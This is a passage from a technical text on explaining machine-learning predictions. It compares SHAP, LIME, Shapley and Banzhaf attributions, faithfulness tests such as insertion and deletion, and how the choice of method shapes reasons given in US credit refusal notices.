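Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. In a separate study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, each saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation, yet participants said in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. High rank correlation evidently does not guarantee that people will see two explanations as the same.

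When participants saw some disagreement, they could choose one of the two explanations or answer that it depends. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient method Gradient × Input in 7%. Their most common reasons for choosing an explanation were the theory behind the method or its publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the view that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

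None of these reasons shows that an explanation describes the model correctly. Intuition is particularly risky, because people often use explanations to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and a correct explanation of such a model may look wrong. One participant gave a better answer, saying that the choice depends on whether one wants to compare the person with a baseline or understand how the model behaves on similar inputs.

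Fourteen participants said they had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or good documentation, and five had no way to resolve the disagreements. Only two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The paper's headline figure of 86% who used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

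*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes agreement between explanation methods an objective when training the model. This could help someone who wants a model that is easier to explain. It does not help with a model already in use, and two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) compares its own Shapley-based and Banzhaf-based scores, which are not the standard SHAP scores, on two datasets, Openstack and Qt. It uses rank-biased overlap, which compares the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, giving more weight to the top of the list. The two sets of scores had an overlap of 0.97 for every prediction. No pair of methods on these datasets had a higher overlap, so 0.97 may well be the value for identical rankings. The mean overlap of either set with SHAP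 was only 0.10 on Openstack and 0.13 on Qt. On these datasets, switching between Shapley and Banzhaf weights made almost no difference to the rankings, while the other differences from SHAP changed them almost completely.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how much SHAP and LIME rankings change when a numeric feature, age, is divided into bins. The median rank correlation between the explanations before and after binning was at least 0.979, and the median overlap of the top one, three and five features was 100%. But with three bins of equal width, age moved by at least one place in 80% of SHAP explanations and 62% of LIME explanations. An auditor interested in age would therefore notice a change that barely affects the overall correlation.

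In the same paper, two LIME runs on unchanged data with different random seeds had a rank correlation of 0.944, which gives a benchmark for sampling error. Binning age while keeping the seed left the correlation at 0.986 or above. Explanations with the same seed share their random draws, so this higher correlation doesn't show that bins make LIME more stable. However, someone who compared one LIME run before binning with another after it, using different seeds, could easily mistake sampling error for an effect of the bins.

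*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies SHAP and LIME to sets of models that predict about equally well. The top feature differed in 10 to 12% of the comparisons between two models under SHAP, but in almost none under LIME. On wine-quality data, all 27 models had the same top feature under LIME across all the test inputs, although they came from two model families.

The paper attributes this to LIME's linear fits, which tend to pick the same dominant feature, and argues that SHAP preserves more of the variation between models. LIME's default settings for tables may also contribute. They produce explanations that mostly reflect rows differing from the input in most columns, and averaging over those rows would hide local differences between models. Agreement between LIME's top features therefore does not show that LIME is more accurate, and it could mislead someone who wants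 to know how two models differ.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two explanations of the same output can differ because they use different removal rules, weightings or other settings, or because their estimates contain errors. The studies differ in how many of these factors they hold fixed.

| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Karczmarz and colleagues, Shapley against Banzhaf | Weighting, and rounding errors in deep trees | Model, features and removal rule, with no random sampling |
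| Krishna and colleagues, LIME against KernelSHAP on images | Weighting, LIME's other settings and possibly the replacement colour | Model and regions |
| Krishna and colleagues, LIME against KernelSHAP on tables and text | Weighting, settings and probably the removal rule | Model |
| *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, before and after binning | The form of one feature | Method and random seed |
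| *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, two LIME runs | Random seed | Everything else |

Only the first and last rows come close to isolating a single cause, and no row isolates the removal rule. The disagreement between LIME and SHAP on tabular data is therefore not good evidence that their weightings produce very different explanations.

We can separate the effects of the removal rule and the weighting exactly in a small model. The bank's model from earlier outputs 100 for applicants with a high income, a steady job and no debts, and we explain its output for an applicant with all three. LIME's removal rule for tabular data replaces a removed value with that feature's other value, so v is 100 for the full set and 0 for any other. LIME's default kernel width for three columns gives weighted Banzhaf values with p = 0.57. The table shows income's score under each combination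 of rule and weighting, assuming unlimited copies and no penalty.

| Weighting | Marginal rule | LIME's rule for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 29.2 | 33.3 |
| LIME's default | 31.0 | 32.9 |

The usual Shapley score is 29.2 and LIME's is 32.9, a gap of 3.7 points. If we change the removal rule first, the score rises by about 4 points, and changing the weighting then lowers it by less than half a point. If we change the weighting first, it adds 1.8 points and the removal rule adds 1.9. The two changes interact in the same way as features do, so there may be no single correct answer to how much each contributed to the gap. Showing the scores for all four combinations of removal rule and weighting avoids this problem.

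To find the cause of a disagreement in practice, an analyst can work through these steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output of the same model on the same scale, and that they score the same features.
2. Rule out sampling error by comparing the gap between the methods with the spread of each over repeated runs. For a deep tree, compare two implementations instead.
3. Look at the scores of the features that changed places. If they are nearly tied in both explanations, the change of order has little practical importance.
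4. Compute both summaries from one v. With ten features or fewer, this means running the model once on every subset and calculating the Shapley values, the Banzhaf values and LIME's fit from the same stored outputs. With more features, the analyst can merge them into about ten groups, although the results then apply only to the groups.
5. If the disagreement disappears, the removal rule caused it. If it remains, the weighting or LIME's settings did. Setting the penalty to zero, keeping every feature and widening the kernel until LIME returns the Banzhaf values will show which setting matters.
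6. Restore the original removal rules one at a time, and record the scores for each combination of rule and weighting.

The next step also depends on the likely cause. If it is sampling error, the analyst needs to run the model more times. If the two methods remove features by different rules, they measured different things about the input. If it is the weighting, some features probably matter mainly in combination, and the analyst can look for those interactions in the stored outputs.

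## Testing which explanation is more faithful to the model

Even after we know why two explanations disagree, we still have to choose between them. In the photograph of the bicycle, the exact Shapley values rank the wheels and frame above the road, the exact Banzhaf values rank the road first, and neither set contains an error. One way to choose is to check each ranking against the model. If the top features matter most, restoring them first should raise the output quickly, and removing them first should lower it quickly.

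### Insertion and deletion tests

An insertion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Start from an input with every feature removed.
3. Restore the features one at a time in ranked order, and record the model's output each time.
4. Average the n recorded outputs. A higher average is better.

A deletion test starts from the complete input, removes the features in the same order and averages the outputs along the way, so a lower average is better. The tests in this form come from a 2018 paper by Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko, who used them to compare rankings of pixels in photographs.

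In the bicycle photograph, the three parts of the bicycle are interchangeable, so only the road's place in the ranking affects the result.

| Road's place | Outputs as regions return | Insertion score | Outputs as regions disappear | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30, 30, 30, 130 | 55 | 130, 100, 0, 0 | 57.5 |
| Second | 0, 30, 30, 130 | 47.5 | 130, 30, 0, 0 | 40 |
| Third | 0, 0, 30, 130 | 40 | 130, 30, 30, 0 | 47.5 |
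| Last | 0, 0, 100, 130 | 57.5 | 130, 30, 30, 30 | 55 |

The Shapley ranking does slightly better on both tests because it puts the road last, while the Banzhaf ranking puts it first. But both rankings are worse than random on the deletion test, since a random order averages 50 on each test. The best order for deletion hides one part of the bicycle, which removes 100 points at once, and then hides the road. A method that satisfies symmetry gives the three parts equal scores, so it cannot place the road between them.

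A better test score does not always mean a better explanation. In their TreeGrad-Ranker experiments, Li and colleagues include a greedy procedure that, at each step, adds the feature that gives the largest gap between the output for the features chosen so far and the output for all the others. On the photograph, it picks the bicycle's front wheel, then the road, then the other two parts of the bicycle, ending with the rear wheel. This order gives the best result when the deletion score is subtracted from the insertion score, but it would be misleading as an explanation because the two wheels are equally important.

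The tests also don't take the sizes of the scores into account. LIME with its default image settings gives each part of the bicycle 45.3 points and the Shapley value gives each part 33.3, but their test results are identical because both rank the road last. The tests are therefore almost no help in judging the accuracy of an itemised explanation, where the reader takes the scores as amounts.

### The removal rule inside the test

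Both tests require a removal rule, and the choice of rule can determine which explanation scores best. Covert and colleagues compared explanations of a classifier of handwritten digits. The best scores went to explanations that used the same removal rule as the test, both when the test replaced missing pixels with zeros and when it used a surrogate, a second model trained to cope with missing pixels. A comparison between SHAP and LIME, each with its own removal rule, could therefore favor either method, depending on which rule is closer to the test's.

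*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) describes how the choice of reference image can mislead. Petsiuk and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred photograph because the classifier might label an oval patch on plain grey as a balloon. But blurring can make pixels look unimportant if the model can still recognise what was blurred.

Two reasonable tests can give different results. An adversarial image can differ from a photograph in only a few pixels and still be classified differently. A deletion test that moves from the photograph towards this image would suggest that a few pixels decide the outcome, while an insertion test that starts from a blurred background might suggest that many do. Hama and colleagues regard both results as correct because the tests address different questions. With tabular data, the reference can be another real applicant,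 and the test then measures how quickly one applicant's score turns into the other's.

Both tests, like the scores themselves, rely on unnatural inputs. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) avoids this by removing features from the training data and retraining the model. This takes a lot of computation, and it produces a different model, which is a drawback for anyone auditing the original. If the bank's model is retrained without income, it can learn to rely on the steady job instead, and income will seem to matter less than it did to the original model.

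### Tests that include LIME

Petsiuk and colleagues compared their method, RISE, with LIME and other methods for explaining an image classifier, and RISE did well. LIME gives every pixel in a region the same score, which puts it at a disadvantage in tests that rank individual pixels.

Hama and colleagues compared LIME with KernelSHAP and four methods that use the model's internals. They explained a neural network that predicts house prices in Bangalore and a model of particle physics data from CERN. Because a regression output can start at any value and either rise or fall, they measured the area between the insertion curve and the straight line joining its ends. KernelSHAP performed best overall on the two datasets. Integrated Gradients, which is much faster, was nearly as good.

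This is evidence for KernelSHAP over LIME, but it comes from only two datasets, and LIME's result depends on its settings. With v from the photograph, LIME ranks the road last under its default image settings and first under its default table settings. Neither comparison includes Banzhaf values.

Hama and colleagues also proved that ranking by Shapley value gives the best possible insertion score when the model is an increasing function of a sum of separate effects, as logistic regression is. With a fixed baseline, the same holds for Banzhaf values, and for LIME if it fits all subsets. If income has a larger effect than the job, adding income to any set of other features raises the output more than adding the job does. All three methods compare the two features over such sets, so they all rank income higher. The insertion test therefore cannot distinguish them on logistic regression. It can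 do so only when the model has other kinds of interactions, and then the Shapley order may not be the best.

### Shapley weights against other weights

*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) gave early evidence that Shapley weights need not rank features best. It describes simple settings in which the Shapley value gives a larger score to a less influential feature. This happens because the Shapley value gives every size of feature set the same total weight, although a feature's effect may be more informative at some sizes than at others. WeightedSHAP learns from the data which sizes to emphasise. On several real datasets, its top features reproduced the model's predictions better than the top features by Shapley value did. Some improvement is expected, because WeightedSHAP can choose among many weightings, including Shapley's.

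Later tests use the Beta Shapley values as the alternatives. Like the Shapley value, these average the weighted Banzhaf values over p, but they weight each p in proportion to

p^(β − 1) × (1 − p)^(α − 1)

Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value. A larger α puts more weight on small sets, and a larger β puts more on large ones. In the photograph, each part of the bicycle scores 16.7 under Beta(2, 1), 33.3 under the Shapley value and 50 under Beta(1, 2). The road scores 30 under all three.

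In the TreeGrad-Ranker paper, Li and colleagues tested nine Beta Shapley values and the Banzhaf value on nine datasets. They trained decision trees and explained 200 predictions from each, using the path-dependent removal rule both to compute the attributions and to test them. For each prediction they reported whichever Beta Shapley value did best. The Beta Shapley value with the best insertion score often did not have the best deletion score, so no single weighting was best for both.

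Their own method, TreeGrad-Ranker, did significantly better than all of these on insertion. In the abstract they claim the same for deletion, but in the results section they call the method only "competitive" there. TreeGrad-Ranker gives each feature its own probability of being present, starting at one half, and adjusts these probabilities to widen the gap between the output for the features it keeps and the output for those it leaves out. Each feature's score is its average slope over the steps. In the photograph, the first step gives the Banzhaf values, which put the road first. All the probabilities then rise to 1, where the slopes are 30 for the road and 50 for each part of the bicycle, so after 100 steps each part averages 49.75 and the road comes last. The method's success is less surprising because it optimizes nearly the same thing that the two tests measure.

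The July 2026 paper on nonlinear attribution gives the clearest comparison between Banzhaf and Shapley weights. Li and colleagues trained a model of five boosted trees on each of 12 datasets and averaged the insertion scores of 100 predictions. The scores in the table use the sum of the recorded outputs, not their average.

| Dataset | Best of ten Beta Shapley values | Banzhaf | 5-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
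| GPSP | 10.28 | 10.32 | 10.77 |
| FOTP | 30.56 | 31.52 | 33.50 |
| wave_energy | 17.65 | 17.77 | 18.09 |
| jannis | 24.21 | 24.53 | 27.27 |
| spambase | 26.83 | 26.67 | 26.74 |
| superconduct | 31.64 | 31.58 | 31.67 |
| letter | 1.44 | 1.85 | 2.48 |
| pendigits | 4.52 | 4.78 | 4.84 |
| EES | 4.44 | 4.35 | 4.40 |
| WQW | 2.68 | 2.84 | 2.89 |
| elevators | 8.12 | 8.01 | 8.04 |
| credit | 3.36 | 3.37 | 3.29 |

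The Banzhaf value beat the best Beta Shapley value on eight datasets. The ten Beta Shapley candidates included the ordinary Shapley value, so the Banzhaf value beat that too on at least those eight. This is modest evidence in favour of Banzhaf values for rankings, since several of the margins are tiny, the models are all small tree ensembles, and there was no deletion test. Every candidate also had α or β equal to 1, so none concentrated its weight on medium-sized sets as the Banzhaf value does. One that did, such as Beta(8, 8), might have performed equally well.

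The 5-norm method beat the Banzhaf value on 11 of the 12 datasets. Like the Banzhaf value, it can be computed by fitting a linear model to all subsets with equal weights, but it minimises the fifth power of the errors instead of their squares, so large errors count for more. In the photograph, the Banzhaf fit's largest error is on images with the complete bicycle, which it scores 50 points too low. The 5-norm fit reduces this error by giving each part of the bicycle 31.4 points instead of 25. The road still gets 30 points, so it now ranks last, which gives the best order for insertion.

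For datasets with more than 30 features, Li and colleagues had to estimate the 5-norm scores from a sample of subsets, while the Shapley and Banzhaf scores were exact, so the comparison if anything understates the 5-norm method's advantage. The 5-norm method still was not the best on every dataset; counting all the variants they tried, five methods each came first on at least one.

### Different models with the same scores

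Li and colleagues made the 5-norm method nonlinear because they think linearity makes attribution scores unreliable. A value function v for n features has 2ⁿ outputs, and an attribution method reduces them to n scores. With four features, a linear method reduces 16 outputs to four scores, so v can change in at least 12 independent ways without changing any score.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 25 points each for a high income, a steady job, savings and an account with the bank. A second model gives the same outputs except when exactly two of these facts are known.

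| Facts known | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Income and job | 50 | 90 |
| Savings and account | 50 | 90 |
| Income and savings | 50 | 10 |
| Job and account | 50 | 10 |
| Income and account, or job and savings | 50 | 50 |

Each fact belongs to one pair that gains 40 points and one that loses 40, so these changes cancel. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are 25 for every fact in both models. LIME's coefficients are also 25, as long as its weights depend only on how many facts are present and it fits all subsets without a penalty. These equal values don't indicate which order of restoring the facts is better, but in the second model the order affects the insertion score. Restoring income and then the job gives 72.5, while restoring income, then savings, then the job gives 52.5.

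Li and colleagues turn this into a general result, Proposition 1 of the TreeGrad-Ranker paper. For any set S, let

D(S) = ½ [ v(S) − v(N without S) ]

Someone sees only the attribution scores and has to judge whether D is larger for one set of features, S₁, than for another, S₂. If the method is linear and there are more than three features, one can choose S₁ and S₂ so that no rule for judging from the scores beats a coin toss in the worst case. For any rule, the lowest chance of a correct answer among models where D(S₁) is larger, plus the lowest chance among models where it is not, is at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

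Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues had already proved a related result about the model itself in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, journal version 2024). For moderately rich classes of models, a condition neural networks easily meet, methods that are linear and complete (another name for efficient) can fail to improve on random guessing about how a model behaves. This applies to tasks such as finding features the model should not rely on, or telling an applicant what to change.

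A third theorem, from the July 2026 paper, is that with three or more features, one can change v so that its Shapley values stay the same but different feature orders get the best score on an insertion test. The three results do not all apply to the same methods.

| Result | Shapley | Banzhaf | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilodeau and colleagues, for linear and efficient methods | Yes | No, because it is not efficient | No, because it is not efficient |
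| Proposition 1, for linear methods with more than three features | Yes | Yes | Only if it uses the same weighted copies for every model and keeps every feature |
| The theorem on insertion orders | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |

Giving up efficiency therefore takes Banzhaf values outside Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem but not outside Proposition 1.

These theorems may describe only worst cases, because they allow v to be almost any function, including ones that no training process would produce. They also do not show how often the problem occurs. If v has no interactions, the scores determine it up to a constant, and ranking features by score gives the best insertion result. On the eight tabular datasets in the Kernel Banzhaf experiments, the models seemed nearly additive, so the scores probably left out little.

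Li and colleagues offer a possible answer to this. They construct two value functions for four features. The Shapley ranking gets the best possible insertion score for each function, but the worst possible score for their sum. A random search found this example instantly, so such cases are common among arbitrary functions. But the example's values vary between −10 and 9 with no pattern, and trained models are rarely so erratic. I think this objection is largely right for small tabular models, but much weaker for models with strong interactions, such as a language model that needs two passages together to answer a question.

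Dropping linearity does not remove the problem either. The 5-norm method also gives every fact 25 points in both of the bank's models, because the errors of +40 and −40 cancel whatever power they are raised to. Any short list of scores leaves something out, but the 12 datasets suggest that a nonlinear method sometimes leaves out less than a linear one for the models people actually explain.

A linear model fitted with equal weights explains all the variation in the first bank's outputs but only 61% of the variation in the second's. Reporting this percentage with Banzhaf values, as one can with LIME, would at least warn the reader that the two banks' models differ.

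Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to get the answer directly. If an auditor wants to know whether a different postcode would have changed a decision, the simplest check is to change the postcode and run the model again, which requires no attribution method.

### Choosing where the explanation should be accurate

Another way to test an explanation is to treat it as a simple model and measure how well it predicts the real one. Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju developed this view in 2022 and showed that LIME, KernelSHAP and several gradient methods all approximate the model with a simpler function, but differ in which inputs they try to match and how they measure the error. They also proved that no method can be the best approximation for every neighbourhood of inputs.

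In the photograph example, each method's scores and an intercept define a linear model that predicts the output for any subset of regions. The intercept is 0 for the Shapley values, −25 for the Banzhaf values and −66.9 for LIME. The second and third columns give the root mean square error of these predictions, in points.

| Linear model | Every subset weighted equally | Subsets weighted by LIME's kernel | Whole photograph | Grey image |
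|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 45.6 | 50.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 25.0 | 30.2 | 50 | 25 |
| LIME, default kernel | 32.3 | 26.4 | 29 | 67 |

Each method does best by its own standard. The Shapley values match the model's output exactly on the whole photograph and the grey image, but have much larger errors on the images in between. Banzhaf values do best of the three methods on subsets drawn by coin toss, but this follows from their definition and would be true for any model.

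The test becomes informative once the analyst has a reason to care about particular subsets. If applicants usually leave one or two fields of a form blank, the analyst should test how well the explanation predicts the model's output when one or two features are missing. If a search system supplies a language model with about half of the relevant passages each time, subsets drawn by coin toss are realistic test cases. The right error measure also depends on the analyst's goal. Squared error suits an analyst who wants good predictions on average, and a higher power of the error suits one who needs to avoid large mistakes.

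### Features that cannot change the decision

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé judge attribution scores by a standard from formal logic. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that would stop being sufficient if it lost any member. They object to SHAP because it can give an irrelevant feature a high score and a relevant one a low score.

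For example, suppose a bank's model uses two features, income and whether the applicant has a steady job, to rate from 0 to 100 how closely staff should check an application. It outputs 40 for anyone with a high income. For people with a low income, it outputs 20 if they have a steady job and 100 if they don't. All four combinations are equally common, and we explain the output of 40 for an applicant with a high income and a steady job.

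The high income guarantees the output of 40 by itself, so income is relevant. The job guarantees nothing by itself and adds nothing once income is known, so it is irrelevant. Under the marginal rule, v is 50 with neither fact, 40 with the income, 30 with the job and 40 with both. Income lowers the output by 10 if it comes first and raises it by 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The job lowers the output by 20 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −10.

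Switching to Banzhaf values would not help, because they equal the Shapley values when there are only two features. LIME does no better. With its default settings for tables, unlimited copies and no penalty, it attributes about −11 to income and about −31 to the job.

These scores correctly measure effects on the average output, since the job does change the expected output when the income is unknown. Marques-Silva and colleagues ask instead what guarantees the output. A reader who sees 0 for income and −10 for the job will probably be misled into concluding that the job determined the result and the income did not.

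Changing the value function solves the problem. Let v(S) be 1 if the feature set S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, because any sufficient set that contains the feature also contains a minimal sufficient set that excludes it. The feature therefore never changes v, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both zero by the null player axiom. In the example, income scores 1 and the job scores 0.

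*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* points out that this value function is coarse because it treats all insufficient sets alike. The paper illustrates its alternative with a classifier that has three features. For the input it considers, any two features are sufficient and no single one is, so the three features tie, just as the three party blocs did. But changing the classification requires changing two features, and there is one way to do this with features 1 and 2, four with features 1 and 3, and two with features 2 and 3.

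The paper's value function credits a set of features for each of these changes that it blocks. Fixing either feature of a pair blocks every change that needs both, so the two features share the credit equally. After division by the number of pairs, feature 3 scores 1, feature 1 scores 5/6 and feature 2 scores 1/2. Irrelevant features still score zero because they appear in none of the minimal changes.

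The Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical in this example because every change involves exactly two features. If most changes on real data also involve only one or two features, that would help explain why the paper's two sets of scores ranked features almost identically on Openstack and Qt but differed greatly from SHAP.

These scores have drawbacks too. For decision trees, one can build the new value function in time polynomial in the number of paths through the tree, but in general the number of minimal changes can grow exponentially with the number of features. A guarantee also has to hold for every possible input, however unrealistic. If the only way to reverse a loan decision involves a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, age and work experience both count as relevant, even though no such applicant can exist.

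## Reporting the scores to the people who use them

Someone usually rounds attribution scores, drops the smaller ones, groups related columns and describes the rest in words before a reader sees them. Any of these steps can hide a difference between methods or make a small difference change the message. The photograph of the bicycle shows both effects.

| What the report shows | Shapley | Banzhaf | LIME, default image settings |
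|---|---|---|---|
| Every score | Road 30, each bicycle part 33.3 | Road 30, each bicycle part 25 | Road 32.2, each bicycle part 45.3 |
| Bands: moderate from 20 to 40, strong above 40 | All moderate | All moderate | Road moderate, bicycle parts strong |
| The top region only | A part of the bicycle | The road | A part of the bicycle |
| The three bicycle scores added up | Road 30, bicycle 100 | Road 30, bicycle 75 | Road 32, bicycle 136 |
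| The bicycle scored as one region | Road 30, bicycle 100 | Road 30, bicycle 100 | Road 30, bicycle 100 |

If the reports show the scores in bands, a reader can't tell the Shapley report from the Banzhaf report. If they show only the top region, the Shapley report suggests that the classifier recognises bicycles, and the Banzhaf report suggests that it recognises roads. Three regions also tie for the top Shapley score, so a reader who sees only "front wheel" won't learn that the frame counts just as much.

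The methods agree when the bicycle is scored as one region, because the only interaction is then inside that region. Grouping the road with the front wheel instead would leave three features interacting, so the methods would still disagree.

Rounding can also break an axiom. The Shapley values round to 33, 33, 33 and 30, which add up to 129 instead of 130. Raising one of the 33s to 34 restores the total, but then the three interchangeable parts no longer have the same score. It is better to keep the rounded scores and note that they may not add up to the total because of rounding.

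### What American law requires of a credit refusal

Credit refusals in the United States are a good test of these steps, because the law requires lenders to reduce a decision to a few reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. Telling the applicant only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the rule. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* includes these points:

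- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The notice need not explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is acceptable.
- The lender may choose its method. One accepted method picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants.

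A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to list up to four factors that hurt that score, or five if the number of credit inquiries was one of them. This list does not replace the reasons for the refusal. The credit score and the lender's decision are different outputs, and a lender may need to explain both.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation, so the duty to give accurate reasons remains, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They add that the CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B left the notice requirements in place. Those amendments took effect on July 21, 2026, and mainly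 limit discrimination claims. Two organisations challenged them in court in October, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

States can require more. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them and let them correct errors. A list of the four highest-scoring features would not meet that requirement.

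The two accepted methods for choosing reasons fit a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. Such a scorecard has no interactions, so all three weightings give a factor a score equal in size to the applicant's shortfall on it, provided the marginal rule takes its replacement rows from the comparison group. The choice of weighting matters only when a lender's model contains interactions, and the official interpretation does not explain how to divide those among the factors.

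### How the choice of method changes the notice

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values for these notices. Their method groups related columns into factors and compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It divides the difference between their scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

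Shanklin and colleagues give an example where this could mislead the applicant. A short credit history and high utilization (the share of available credit in use) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The Banzhaf values in the table are not from their paper.

| Factor | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Drop from correcting this factor alone |
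|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the utilization figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor. Banzhaf values produce the same notice, because the interaction involves only two factors. If the interaction required a third factor and the three together added 8, each would have a Shapley value of 2.7 and a Banzhaf value of 2. One of them would then replace inquiries in second place under the Shapley value but not under the Banzhaf value.

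Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would bring back the problem with duplicate features, since two factors that are each enough to trigger a penalty would both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose it as a replacement. A lender can still use it to check whether correcting an unnamed factor would help more than correcting a named one, which takes ten extra runs of the model if there are ten factors.

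The comparison group can change the notice even when the weighting stays the same. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used the same model to compare one simulated applicant, who had a recent serious delinquency and a utilization of 53%, with two groups. Compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, the applicant's largest disadvantage was delinquency. Compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like the applicant's, and whose average utilization was 27%, it was revolving credit, the factor that includes utilization.

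Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, since the notice should explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved. I find this convincing, but the lender still has to choose which people near the threshold to use. It should do so before looking at the results, since otherwise it could pick whichever comparison gives the least awkward reason.

Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and utilization as one factor because utilization is the balance divided by the limit, and changing one without the others produces an impossible record. The group's Shapley value may not equal the sum of its columns' values, so a lender cannot get it by adding up TreeSHAP scores. The lender also cannot tell from a high group score whether the trouble is a high balance or a low limit.

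The last step is to put the factor into words. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes reasons from the regulation's sample form, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Such broad phrases can hide a disagreement between two methods that picked different columns about the same debt. They can also be too vague to help an applicant find an error.

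### A test on 3,000 refused applicants

In the main published test of tools for explaining credit refusals, the reasons depended heavily on the tool. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, worked with the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab on American credit bureau data. They took 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10% and collected the four main drivers of each refusal from nine tools. Five of the tools came from companies, and the research team set up the other four from open-source packages. Of the nine, six used SHAP and three used LIME.

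One test paired a refused applicant with another who closely matched them on the four named features. If those features drove the refusal, the model should refuse the other applicant too. The table shows how often the model approved the other applicant, so lower numbers are better.

| Source of the four features | Complex models | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Four SHAP tools that ranked by signed score | 4% | 9% |
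| All six SHAP tools | 9% | 8% |
| Three LIME tools | 28% | 18% |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% |

The averages for the complex models imply about 19% for the two SHAP tools that ranked features by absolute size. Ranking this way is a reporting decision. If a long credit history lowered someone's predicted risk by 3 points and their debts raised it by 2, ranking by absolute size would put the long history first among the reasons for refusing them.

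A second test changed the four features in the applicant's favour. With complex models, an average of 13% of applicants were then approved when the features came from the signed SHAP tools, and 3% when they came from the LIME tools. With logistic regression, LIME did better, at 16% against 9% for SHAP. Changing the named features usually wasn't enough to get a loan.

Two SHAP tools shared on average 2.4 of their four features for logistic regression and 1.3 for the complex models. Two LIME tools shared on average 1.1 for logistic regression and fewer than one for the complex models. Grouping the features into 14 categories by description raised the agreement by a little less than one feature. Grouping them into four loan types raised it further, but with so few categories some agreement would occur by chance.

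These results concern the features behind the reasons. Blattner and Spiess could not test the final wording because the credit bureau required them to hide some feature descriptions from the companies. The tools also differed in more than their weighting, and none used Banzhaf values, so the test does not show how a notice would change if a lender changed only from Shapley to Banzhaf values.

### What people do with LIME and SHAP explanations

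An accurate explanation may still fail to help its reader. Ribeiro and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on this in their LIME paper. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no control group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, but the change is large. The task was also easy for LIME, because the fault was visible in a single region of the image.

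In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Participants guessed a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods, and gave more than 2,000 answers. LIME improved their accuracy on tabular data by about 11 percentage points, but had no clear effect on text. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it had helped them. This is a reason to be wary of choosing a method because readers like it, as many of the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed seemed to do.

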